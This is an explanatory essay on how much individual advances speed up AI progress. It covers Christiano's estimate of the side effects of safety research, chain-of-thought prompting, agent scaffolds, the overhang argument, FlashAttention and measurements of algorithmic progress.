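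The result of this check depends on the total it starts from. Another commenter doubted that the big companies could spend so much so quickly and guessed that they would invest about $50 billion together in 2023. If that was right, $10 billion was an increase of 20%, and the same calculation gives more than six months. Later figures suggest that Habryka's total was too high, since the four largest buyers of data centres reached $251 billion of capital spending only in 2024, and not all of it was for AI. The growth in chips also suggests a larger effect than Christiano's estimate. The surge of 2023 equalled about eleven months of growth in computing capacity. If ChatGPT caused a quarter of that surge, it added nearly twelve weeks of growth, though the arrival date would move by less to the extent that progress also needs ideas.

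### The side effects of safety research

Safety researchers face a different calculation from the one a product firm faces, because their work has a benefit to set against any acceleration. Christiano proposed a simple way to compare the two in the discussion of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*:

harm from side effects / benefit to safety = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. Christiano used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.

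B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities by accident, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.

C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He set C to 10 because he thought safety research was only one of perhaps ten equally useful things that people do in the time available.

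In one month, safety researchers advance their own field by a month and accidentally advance capabilities by A × B months. Each of those months of capabilities progress does C times as much harm as a month of safety research does good, so the total harm is A × B × C times the benefit. With Christiano's values for A, B and C, a month of safety research speeds up capabilities by 45 minutes to 7 hours, and the harm is 1 to 10% of the benefit.

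He suspected that many people in AI safety would put B much higher. They often seemed to think that safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as they would if they were trying to, which makes B equal to 1. Some estimates of B for the most valuable alignment work seemed closer to 10. The table shows how these values of B change the result when C stays at 10.

| Value of B | Who holds it, according to Christiano | Harm as a share of benefit if A = 1% | If A = 10% |
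|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Christiano himself | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | Many in AI safety | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | Many in AI safety, for good alignment work | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100%, the side effects cancel the whole benefit. So someone who believes B is 10 should avoid much of this research, while someone who shares Christiano's view can mostly ignore the problem. Christiano regarded B as the most important disagreement. He wrote that side effects become worth thinking about at B = 1 and a major consideration in choosing projects at B = 10.

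Christiano thought his own range was too pessimistic. It was based on the assumption that only capability research brings AGI closer, but he credited that research with less than 30% of the total, alongside chips, investment and experience with products, so his personal estimate was about 1%. He added that a community loses a lot by avoiding side effects entirely. He guessed that one that gives up 30% of its research topics loses at least two to four times as much as one that does 30% less of everything, because researchers crowd into the remaining topics.

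His estimate could be too low in two ways. First, Nate Soares, another safety researcher, argues that alignment research must proceed one step at a time, while many people can work on capabilities in parallel. If so, lost time hurts safety more, and C should be higher. Christiano disagreed and thought Soares had offered no real evidence. Second, B is an average. Most safety projects may have almost no effect on capabilities, while a few, perhaps including RLHF, have a larger effect than ordinary capability research. A researcher choosing a project needs the value for that project, which could be far from the average.

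The software company's work has no safety benefit to weigh against the harm, but A × B still gives a rough estimate of that harm. If the firm employs one in ten thousand of the people working on AI capabilities, and they are as effective as average, a year of their work moves the date by less than an hour.

### The inputs that remain guesses

The formulas convert a gain into days reliably enough, but someone has to estimate the size of the gain. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about its size even for RLHF, which both knew well. Christiano cited two versions of GPT-3.5, one that OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated answers and one that it had trained with a full reward model. He saw only modest differences between them. Habryka cited the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, apparently after training it without RLHF. It behaved so badly that he called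 it economically unviable. Another commenter thought that Microsoft had just trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Nobody outside Microsoft knew for certain how the company had trained it.

How long a rival would have taken to make the same advance is also a guess, as is the share of progress that comes from inputs that arrive on their own schedule. No experiment could settle C, because it is partly a value judgement and changes as society responds to AI. Researchers can use benchmark data to estimate the growth rate, but those data cannot separate one firm's contribution from all the others.

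Conjecture questioned whether capability is a single quantity that everyone pushes in the same direction. It argued that AI did not have to develop through ever larger general language models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to that approach, and without them the field might have spent years on smaller, specialised systems that would have been easier to make safe. An advance that changes which approach a field pursues can matter far more than its immediate gain in performance. Christiano thinks that fundamentals such as cheaper computing matter more, and that Habryka overstates the role of chance in the history of technology.

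In at least one case, a single person may have made a difference of years. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic failed in 1858 after about a month. Grace attributes the eight years before the next working cable mostly to a lack of support. Cyrus Field, a businessman, led all five attempts to lay a cable, put in his own money and kept founding new companies after the public had lost confidence. The rule for one-off gains gives years instead of days in his case because hardly anyone else was trying, whereas the makers of the software agent may have a competitor two months behind them.

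## Chain-of-thought prompting and abilities hidden in existing models

In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that rewording a prompt could triple a language model's score on school mathematics without any more training. Getting more out of a trained model through prompts, tools or light additional training is called *elicitation*, and it makes up much of what the software company does to improve its agent. Elicitation needs few chips, so outside firms can do it as well as labs can. If existing models have many abilities that nobody has learned to use, a small firm could produce a large gain. But if those abilities are easy to find, somebody else will soon find them anyway.

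### One problem, with and without written steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the technique with an arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have?

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" gives the example of a model asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The prompt first included a similar problem with only its answer, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls, buys two cans of 3 and ends up with 11. The model answered 27, which is wrong. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer. The added working was short: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11.

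A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece can build on the ones before it. A model that has to answer immediately must do the whole calculation at once, while a model that has written down the intermediate result of 3 only has to add 6 to it. To test whether the steps themselves helped, Wei and colleagues tried several variations of the method with LaMDA, a Google model that solved 6.5% of a set of school word problems without written steps and 14.3% with them. LaMDA solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer.

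Larger models gained much more. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on the same problems, GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%, and Codex, OpenAI's programming model, from 19.7% to 63.1%. The previous record was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 specially trained for such problems. Current models do far harder mathematics, so these scores are only of historical interest.

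Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models, which tended to write fluent but illogical steps. The smallest PaLM model's score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. The technique also made no difference to the largest PaLM model's score on single-step problems, which was already 94.1%.

Finding the right prompt sometimes took luck. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, and two of them could not write a prompt that worked. A third wrote a prompt that got the model to do the task perfectly. So a few people's failure to get an ability out of a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

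### Did slow spread delay progress?

Others had the idea before Wei and colleagues. Players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, reportedly discovered in 2020 that the model did better when it worked through a problem in steps. In 2021 Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", which let them add numbers of up to ten digits and work out what short programs would do. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes this as a forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers then found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough without worked examples, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes.

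Developers also began to train models on written reasoning. In 2022, Huang and colleagues trained a model on its own chains of reasoning, and its mathematics scores rose. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model.

In a 2023 essay against speeding up AI, Conjecture said that chain-of-thought prompting had stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that this had "drastically" slowed progress. Once the technique was public, many groups trained their models to use it. Conjecture added that better reasoning also made models more useful for the labs' own research and more impressive to customers and investors, so an earlier discovery would have brought money in earlier.

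Christiano thought the delay had made almost no difference. He believed people at the labs had discussed the idea many times, because it is the obvious thing to try on a mathematics problem, and that it became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it. He also asked what training on written reasoning had achieved by then, since as far as he knew neither ChatGPT nor Codex relied on it. He thought any effect the delay did have came almost entirely through investment.

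The results for small models support Christiano's view of the timing. Wei and colleagues found gains only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and in 2020 GPT-3 was almost the only such model that outsiders could use. Their GPT-3 results probably come from a later version with InstructGPT training, so we can't infer from them how much the AI Dungeon players' version would have gained. LaMDA, which was somewhat smaller than GPT-3, still failed six problems out of seven when it wrote out its steps. Conjecture's account of the AI Dungeon circle relies on what several people told it and a Reddit comment, and Christiano's account of the labs relies on his own knowledge. But the scratchpad work shows that other researchers were already close to the idea.

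Conjecture was right that training models to reason would matter. Reasoning models brought the largest speed-up in Epoch AI's data, and Christiano's question about what such training had achieved now has an answer. But o1 came almost three years after the Google paper, although everybody in the field knew the prompting trick during that time. Labs evidently needed other things too, such as stronger models to start from and a way to reward good reasoning. If earlier publicity had brought reasoning models forward by three months, and those models doubled the rate of progress, then by the formula in the last section transformative AI would come six weeks sooner. Six weeks is a lot for a prompting trick, but the three months are a guess, and the true figure could be close to zero.

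### Measuring hidden gains in training compute

A gain in arithmetic is hard to compare with a gain in programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted both into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They call the result the *compute-equivalent gain*, and it takes four steps to calculate:

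1. Measure how well a model trained with an amount of compute C does without the technique.
2. Measure how well the same model does with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to do equally well without it.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The middle-sized version of Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, solved 29.9% of the school problems with written steps. The largest version, with 540 billion, solved only 17.9% without them. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so training the larger model took about nine times as much compute (540/62). On this test, written steps therefore improved the middle-sized model's score more than a ninefold increase in training compute did.

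Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for more than a dozen techniques. Most gave a gain of more than 5, and many more than 20. Some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
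| Training a model to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| InstructGPT training | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

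The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised the review as finding a gain of about fivefold for less than 1% of the original compute. A fivefold gain on one test does not make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute. For example, Davidson and colleagues found that a model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a translation system gained more than twentyfold on arithmetic but almost nothing on translation. The figure for InstructGPT is high partly because people judged it on what OpenAI had trained it to do.

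The individual estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took each figure from a single paper, whose researchers had reason to pick tests that made their technique look good. Davidson's team thinks it overestimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting because Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it a weak baseline. When the team repeated the calculation with newer models, the gains were smaller.

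We can set an upper bound on how much closer chain-of-thought prompting brought transformative AI by converting the ninefold gain into time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective training compute at more than tenfold a year, and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that elicitation and similar techniques add a further threefold. At the combined rate of thirtyfold a year, a ninefold gain equals just under eight months of progress. The actual effect was smaller, because the gain did not apply to every ability that transformative AI needs, and someone else would have found the technique within those eight months.

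The low cost of finding these techniques matters more for outside firms than the exact size of the gains. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson said that many of them don't need large experiments, and that the main input is clever people thinking of new tricks. So a small company can find one without a lab's budget, but its competitors can find it just as cheaply.

### Agent software since 2023

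Developers often call the software around a model a *scaffold* or *harness*. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues updated the 2023 work with results for 18 models from a public leaderboard that runs the same model in more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for one kind of task matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in those cases could be worth two years of progress. After they controlled for price and test difficulty, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in their results than the choice of model.

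This doesn't mean that a better scaffold speeds up AI by two years, because Gundlach and colleagues measured most gains against one general scaffold, and the gains would have been smaller against a better one. They also warn that a scaffold made for one test may not work well on others. On GAIA, a test of research and web-browsing tasks, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

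Companies that build agents also need to know whether the advantage will last when the next model is released. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared a minimal scaffold with more elaborate ones on a set of real software faults. One elaborate scaffold, OpenHands, added 13.6 percentage points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 5.5 points to its successor's, Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a better model leaves fewer faults to fix. But OpenHands also fixed a smaller share of the faults that each model had missed with the minimal scaffold, 29% for the older model and 16% for the newer one. For another scaffold in the comparison, this share hardly changed (22% and 21%).

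The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found a similar narrowing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that labs now train models to do what scaffolds used to do, such as recovering from a failed step and deciding when to stop.

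METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little advantage in elaborate software. METR compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents with its general scaffolds, one of which simply lets the model act, look at the result and act again. Neither company's agent did significantly better. But both companies designed their agents for use with a person who checks the work, and nobody did this in METR's tasks. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, the choice among three scaffolds affected quality only modestly but changed running time a lot.

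Other results suggest that scaffolds still matter for strong models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from its scaffold on the harder questions, where its accuracy varied by up to 28 points. He had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a small change to the instructions still helped GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on tests the change wasn't designed for, though the model used more computation.

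*ReCreate* (2026) tried to measure how much ability a single scaffold leaves unused. One model solved 184 software problems in at least one of five scaffolds, but only 147 in the best one. The difference of 37 problems, or 20% of the 184, probably overstates the hidden ability, because a model that tries the same problem five times will sometimes succeed by luck, even with the same scaffold.

Scaffolds seem to matter less for routine programming than they did, but they still matter a good deal for long or unfamiliar tasks. If the next model will make the software company's improvement unnecessary, the improvement helps customers for a few months and gives the field no lasting head start. It could still have an effect in those months if a lab used the agent for its own research.

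### The argument for using up an overhang

Unused potential of this kind is called an *overhang*. Christiano argued that an overhang makes faster progress now less harmful than it looks, because drawing out an ability today lets the world get used to it earlier and makes later progress slower. Otherwise the ability stays in the models, and somebody may draw it out later, when models are stronger and the jump is more dangerous.

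He gave a numerical example based on his guess that making AI look a year better now brings the arrival of very powerful AI forward by only half a year. If powerful AI was ten years away, the world would have had one year with AI at today's level and nine years with better AI. With the improvement, it skips the first year and has nine and a half years with better AI.

Christiano thinks that later years are worth more, since people take a risk more seriously when it is close and safety researchers can study the systems that matter. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the half-year gained makes up exactly for the year lost. More generally, let *a* be the number of years by which the end moves forward for each year gained now, and let *w* be the value of a later year compared with a present one. Then

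net benefit = (1 − a) × w − 1

In Christiano's example, *a* is 0.5 and *w* is 2, so the net benefit is zero. If the end comes 0.8 years sooner, later years must be worth five times as much to break even. If it comes a full year sooner, no later time is gained and the loss is a whole year, however valuable later years are. The preliminary data from AI Impacts pointed towards this last case, since a large advance did not seem to slow later progress.

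Christiano thought faster progress had probably turned from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, he wrote, AI might have reached its 2023 level by about 2018. Progress would then have been slower, and the world would have had longer to respond. He added that he might later decide he had put the turning point too early, if safety work in 2023 turned out to matter much less than later work. Conjecture placed the turning point earlier, around GPT-2. It also doubted that seeing stronger AI earlier makes people more careful, because interest in AI risk had sometimes led people to build AI faster.

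One critic in the discussion, who worked at OpenAI, gave two conditions for closing an overhang to be clearly good. It must be almost certain that somebody would close it eventually, and closing it early must not speed up later progress. The second condition means that closing it must not attract investment or give researchers new ideas, and that the overhang must not be the last obstacle to AGI. The critic imagined a button that makes half of all the remaining research happen at once, followed by a pause exactly long enough to keep AGI on its original date. Pressing it would give people years to study advanced systems before AGI arrived, but real advances don't come with such a pause.

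Shah replied that nobody in the debate thought advancing capabilities was good in every case, and that a plan can be worthwhile even if it has some bad effects. The critic accepted this and made the weaker claim that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from losing time. Shah asked for an argument for that too. The critic pointed to the money and prestige that draw people towards capability work. Those incentives are a reason to distrust these people's judgement, but they don't show how large the benefit is.

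Chain-of-thought prompting meets the critic's requirement that somebody would have found it anyway. Christiano named it as a poor thing to hold back because it is obvious and takes no time to adopt, so any delay would soon disappear. But it fails the requirement that it lead to nothing further. Written reasoning became the basis for reasoning models, which opened up a new way to spend money on AI and so helped create a larger overhang than the one prompting had used up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that developers can often improve a reasoning model by giving it more computation when it answers.

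Conjecture also denied that a clear line separates using up an overhang from discovering a new capability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes one, under which further training elicits a capability if it only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, and creates one if it extends what the model can do. However, a firm that sees its agent's test score rise cannot tell from the score alone whether it has used up an overhang or added to what AI can do.

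Christiano's argument also weakens as transformative AI gets closer, because it depends on later years being worth more than the present one, and fewer such years remain. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the present is already one of the valuable years. *w* would then be close to 1, and any advance that brought the date forward would do net harm. If Erdil's date of 2040 is closer to correct, much of the most useful safety work may still lie ahead, and an early advance could make up for part of the time it takes away.

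## Who invents the algorithms, and how much each one adds

A better training method lets a lab build a stronger model with the chips it has, while a better prompt or scaffold changes how people use an existing model. University groups and small companies have published many such training methods, but a few have mattered far more than the rest.

### FlashAttention

Almost all current language models are *transformers*, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer compares every piece of a text with every other piece, a step called *attention* that takes up a growing share of the computation as texts get longer. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a university project, showed how to do the same calculation several times faster.

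For a text of N pieces, attention produces a table of N × N scores. It then converts each row of scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a piece = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over the whole row

The output for each piece is an average over all the pieces, using these weights. Doubling the length of the text makes the table four times as large.

The arithmetic is not the slow part. The Nvidia A100, the chip Dao and colleagues used, has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory, plus a tiny store beside each processor that is about ten times as fast. Standard software writes the table of scores to main memory, reads it back to calculate the weights, writes those out and reads them in again, so the processors spend much of their time waiting. FlashAttention avoids this in four steps:

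1. It divides the input into blocks small enough for the fast memory.
2. It calculates the scores for one block and adds them to a running total for each row.
3. With each new block it rescales the earlier result to fit the new total. After the last block, the answer is the same as if the whole row had been in memory at once.
4. Training needs the scores a second time, to work out how to adjust the model. FlashAttention calculates them again instead of storing them.

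In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, this method used more arithmetic than the standard one (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion) but moved only 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3. It ran in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

Attention is only part of training, so the saving on a whole model was smaller. Training the smallest GPT-2 took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 9.5 days using Hugging Face's software and 4.7 days using Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for large models. A lab that already had good software would therefore have sped up training by a factor of about 1.7, rather than the 3.5 gained over Hugging Face. On BERT, an older language model, training with FlashAttention was only 15% faster than Nvidia's speed record.

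The method also made it practical to train on longer texts. With it, GPT-2 could train on texts four times as long and still finish sooner than Megatron-LM did with the original length. The developers say on their page for a later version, *FlashAttention-3*, that the method helped raise the length of text that models can handle from a few thousand tokens to 128,000 in GPT-4. Other advances also contributed, and the developers have an interest in promoting their own method.

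Labs adopted FlashAttention quickly. Within six months it was part of PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, according to *FlashAttention adoption*, a list the developers kept. A year after the release, a post on the site of the cloud-computing company Together AI reported that many organisations and research labs were using it to train and run models. But the code needs rewriting for each new generation of chips, so the group's contribution to the labs also includes four years of maintenance. FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. The paper on a fourth version came out in March 2026, according to Lambda's *FlashAttention-4 gives the NVIDIA Blackwell platform its most optimized attention kernel yet*, and PyTorch's developers worked with Tri Dao, the lead author, to support it.

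### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually state algorithmic progress as the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that this compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on one scale, gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. Its estimate for the models with the most efficient methods of their time is ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that estimates across the literature run from threefold to 60-fold.

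Nobody knows the rate to within a factor of two. Some of the spread in estimates comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while estimates based on test scores also include gains from training models on the kinds of questions the tests contain.

This uncertainty has only a modest effect on the estimated value of a single method. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed by a third, a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, and that the compute for the largest models grows fourfold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the gain is worth about two months of progress. If methods improve 60-fold a year, it is worth just under one month. A twentyfold disagreement about the rate therefore changes the method's value by only about a factor of two. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that nobody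 else would have found the method.

### Two innovations and many small ones

The estimate by Ho and colleagues amounts to a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations produced that gain.

They first took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older design, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. The components included the way the model keeps track of word order, the way it keeps its internal numbers within a stable range, and the rule that adjusts its parameters in training. Most of the newer designs had improved training efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older kind of network that transformers replaced,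 but the actual combined improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with generous published estimates for better data and other innovations that the team did not test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

A gain can also depend on the size of the model, so Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: an LSTM, which is an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it, a transformer with early components, and a transformer with modern components. The modern transformer's advantage over the early one stayed about the same at every size, but its advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023, the team estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain.

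The other innovation that grew with scale was a rule for how to spend compute. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × pieces of text

so a lab with ten times the compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do some of both. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of the increase into a larger model. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow equally, by about 3.2-fold each in this example. They named their demonstration model Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones. At the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the switch to the Chinchilla rule was worth 3.7-fold.

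Together the two innovations account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. All the other innovations combined contributed 2.6-fold, which is less than five months of progress if effective compute grew twelvefold a year. Many people's work went into that progress, so a typical published improvement probably added a few weeks at most, even if nobody else would have found it.

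The exact figures deserve little trust. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so the team had to project its trends across many orders of magnitude of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a total of 6,930-fold for the same research, apparently from another version, so the estimate seems to have changed by a factor of two. The team's two innovations still made up most of the gain when it varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25% either way. But the team ran no experiments on data, and one study it cites claims a tenfold gain from better data selection. The work also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and because it measures efficiency in arithmetic operations, it does not count any gain from FlashAttention, which uses more of them.

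If the finding is roughly right, much of what looks like steady invention is labs gaining more from the transformer as they buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. They estimate that this design is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size, while its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as models get larger, without any new invention. A high measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore doesn't show that new papers contribute much.

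It also means a small group can misjudge its own work. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look like a minor improvement in a small experiment, and a lab with more chips may be the first to learn how large the advantage is.

### What a small group can afford

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied how much compute researchers need to develop new methods. He catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both companies had published unusually full accounts of the training.

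For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the compute for every model its researchers had trained, including variants used for comparison. He separately estimated how fast their hardware was from the number and type of chips. Some methods need few operations but many chips. For example, a method for dividing a model among hundreds of chips may need only a short trial, but the trial requires all of those chips.

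| Innovation | Year | Origin | Operations in the experiments | Hardware, as a number of H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Industry | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Less than 1 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | 2017 | University | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Less than 1 |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to track word order | 2021 | Industry | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| PTD-P, a way to divide training among many chips | 2021 | Industry | Negligible | About 480 |
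| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | Industry | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | University | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several pieces of text at once | 2024 | Industry | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with hardware no faster than eight H100s, which many small companies and university groups can afford. These halves only partly overlap, because several methods needed very few operations but a great many chips. Going by the figures in his catalogue, only about a third of the innovations meet both limits.

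Barnett classes only 7 of the 36 innovations as academic, though, and the rest as industrial. Industry here includes more than frontier labs. For example, the rotary embedding, which both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use, came from a company in China. The catalogue suggests that a lack of chips is not the main thing that keeps outsiders from contributing. Companies may instead employ more of the people who can do this work, or be more likely to use methods from their own researchers. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced for DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own.

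His figures leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the expensive work of showing that a method still works in a large model, which other teams often do. The catalogue also omits whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret, and everything developers do after the initial training. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips might have found ways to test the same ideas with less computing power.

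New methods are also getting more expensive to develop. Excluding methods that needed almost no compute, the compute used in the original experiments grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trends continue, developing a typical new method in 2028 will take hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. By then, small groups may contribute fewer of the methods that labs use.

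Barnett counts every innovation once, so his results don't show which ones mattered. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule were the two most valuable. The Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as many operations as the original transformer experiments. Google's team trained each of its first transformers on one machine with eight chips, each far slower than an H100, so an outside group could have afforded the most important experiment in the catalogue.

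### Whether leading developers have better methods

If the frontier labs had secret methods far better than anything in print, published work would add little to what they can do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such advantages in data on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects, and modelled each score as a sum:

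log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

The release-period effect represents methods the whole field shares. The developer effect represents anything that makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute. The remainder covers everything specific to one model.

At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The best model in the last part of the data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2, the best in the first part. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, which alone could account for the whole improvement. Shared methods increased effective compute only 7.5-fold over the same period, or about 3.5-fold a year. All of this estimated gain came before mid-2024, so the yearly rate is not very meaningful.

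Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and company-specific and shared methods contributed about equally to the drop. Microsoft's models used compute an estimated 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently. Within a single company, the most efficient models could get over 40 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient ones.

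These gaps don't necessarily mean that Microsoft knew something others didn't. Companies can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called *distillation*. Mertens and colleagues count this among a company's own techniques but include only the small model's training compute, so the model looks more efficient than it is. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to rule out that they have no advantage over small developers. Neither company publishes the size of its models, so the team used outside estimates of their compute. The team also left out reasoning models, where many secrets of the past two years are likely to be.

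The results nevertheless fit those of Gundlach and colleagues. Almost all the models in the data are transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage appears in the equation as a benefit of compute, which leaves little progress to attribute to newer methods. An outside group that publishes a more efficient way to train models probably helps developers of small, cheap models more than it helps frontier labs. Such a method could matter more at the frontier if compute grew more slowly, because labs would then have to rely more on better methods.

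### How soon others would have found the same thing

In December 2021, five and a half months before FlashAttention appeared, Rabe and Staats published an attention method that also worked in blocks and recalculated the scores instead of storing them. Their method reduced memory use, as they intended, but was no faster than standard attention. Dao and colleagues focused on reducing how often the chip has to move data, which made FlashAttention faster. They thanked Rabe and Staats for discussing the algorithm with them, and built their software on Nvidia's published code. Nvidia had skilled engineers and a commercial reason to make its chips faster, so it would probably have produced something similar within a year or two. But a team can have most of an idea and still miss the valuable part, as Rabe and Staats did.

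Barnett's catalogue contains other near coincidences. Two methods for dividing large models among many chips, tensor parallelism and ZeRO, appeared 17 days apart in the autumn of 2019. In 2022, two papers on using less precise numbers to save memory and time came out ten weeks apart. The methods in each pair differ, but they show that several teams were working on the same obstacle at the same time, so if one team had stopped, the others could have continued. However, a list of successful methods can't show how many good ideas nobody else was pursuing.

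The Chinchilla rule took much longer. More than two years passed between the advice from Kaplan and colleagues and its correction, although that advice affected how labs spent their largest budgets. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to experimenting on models that were too small and leaving some parameters out of the count. The delay was probably due largely to the amount of compute needed to check the advice. DeepMind's experiments took about a third as much compute as training GPT-3, and few organisations could use that much to test a rule that seemed to work.

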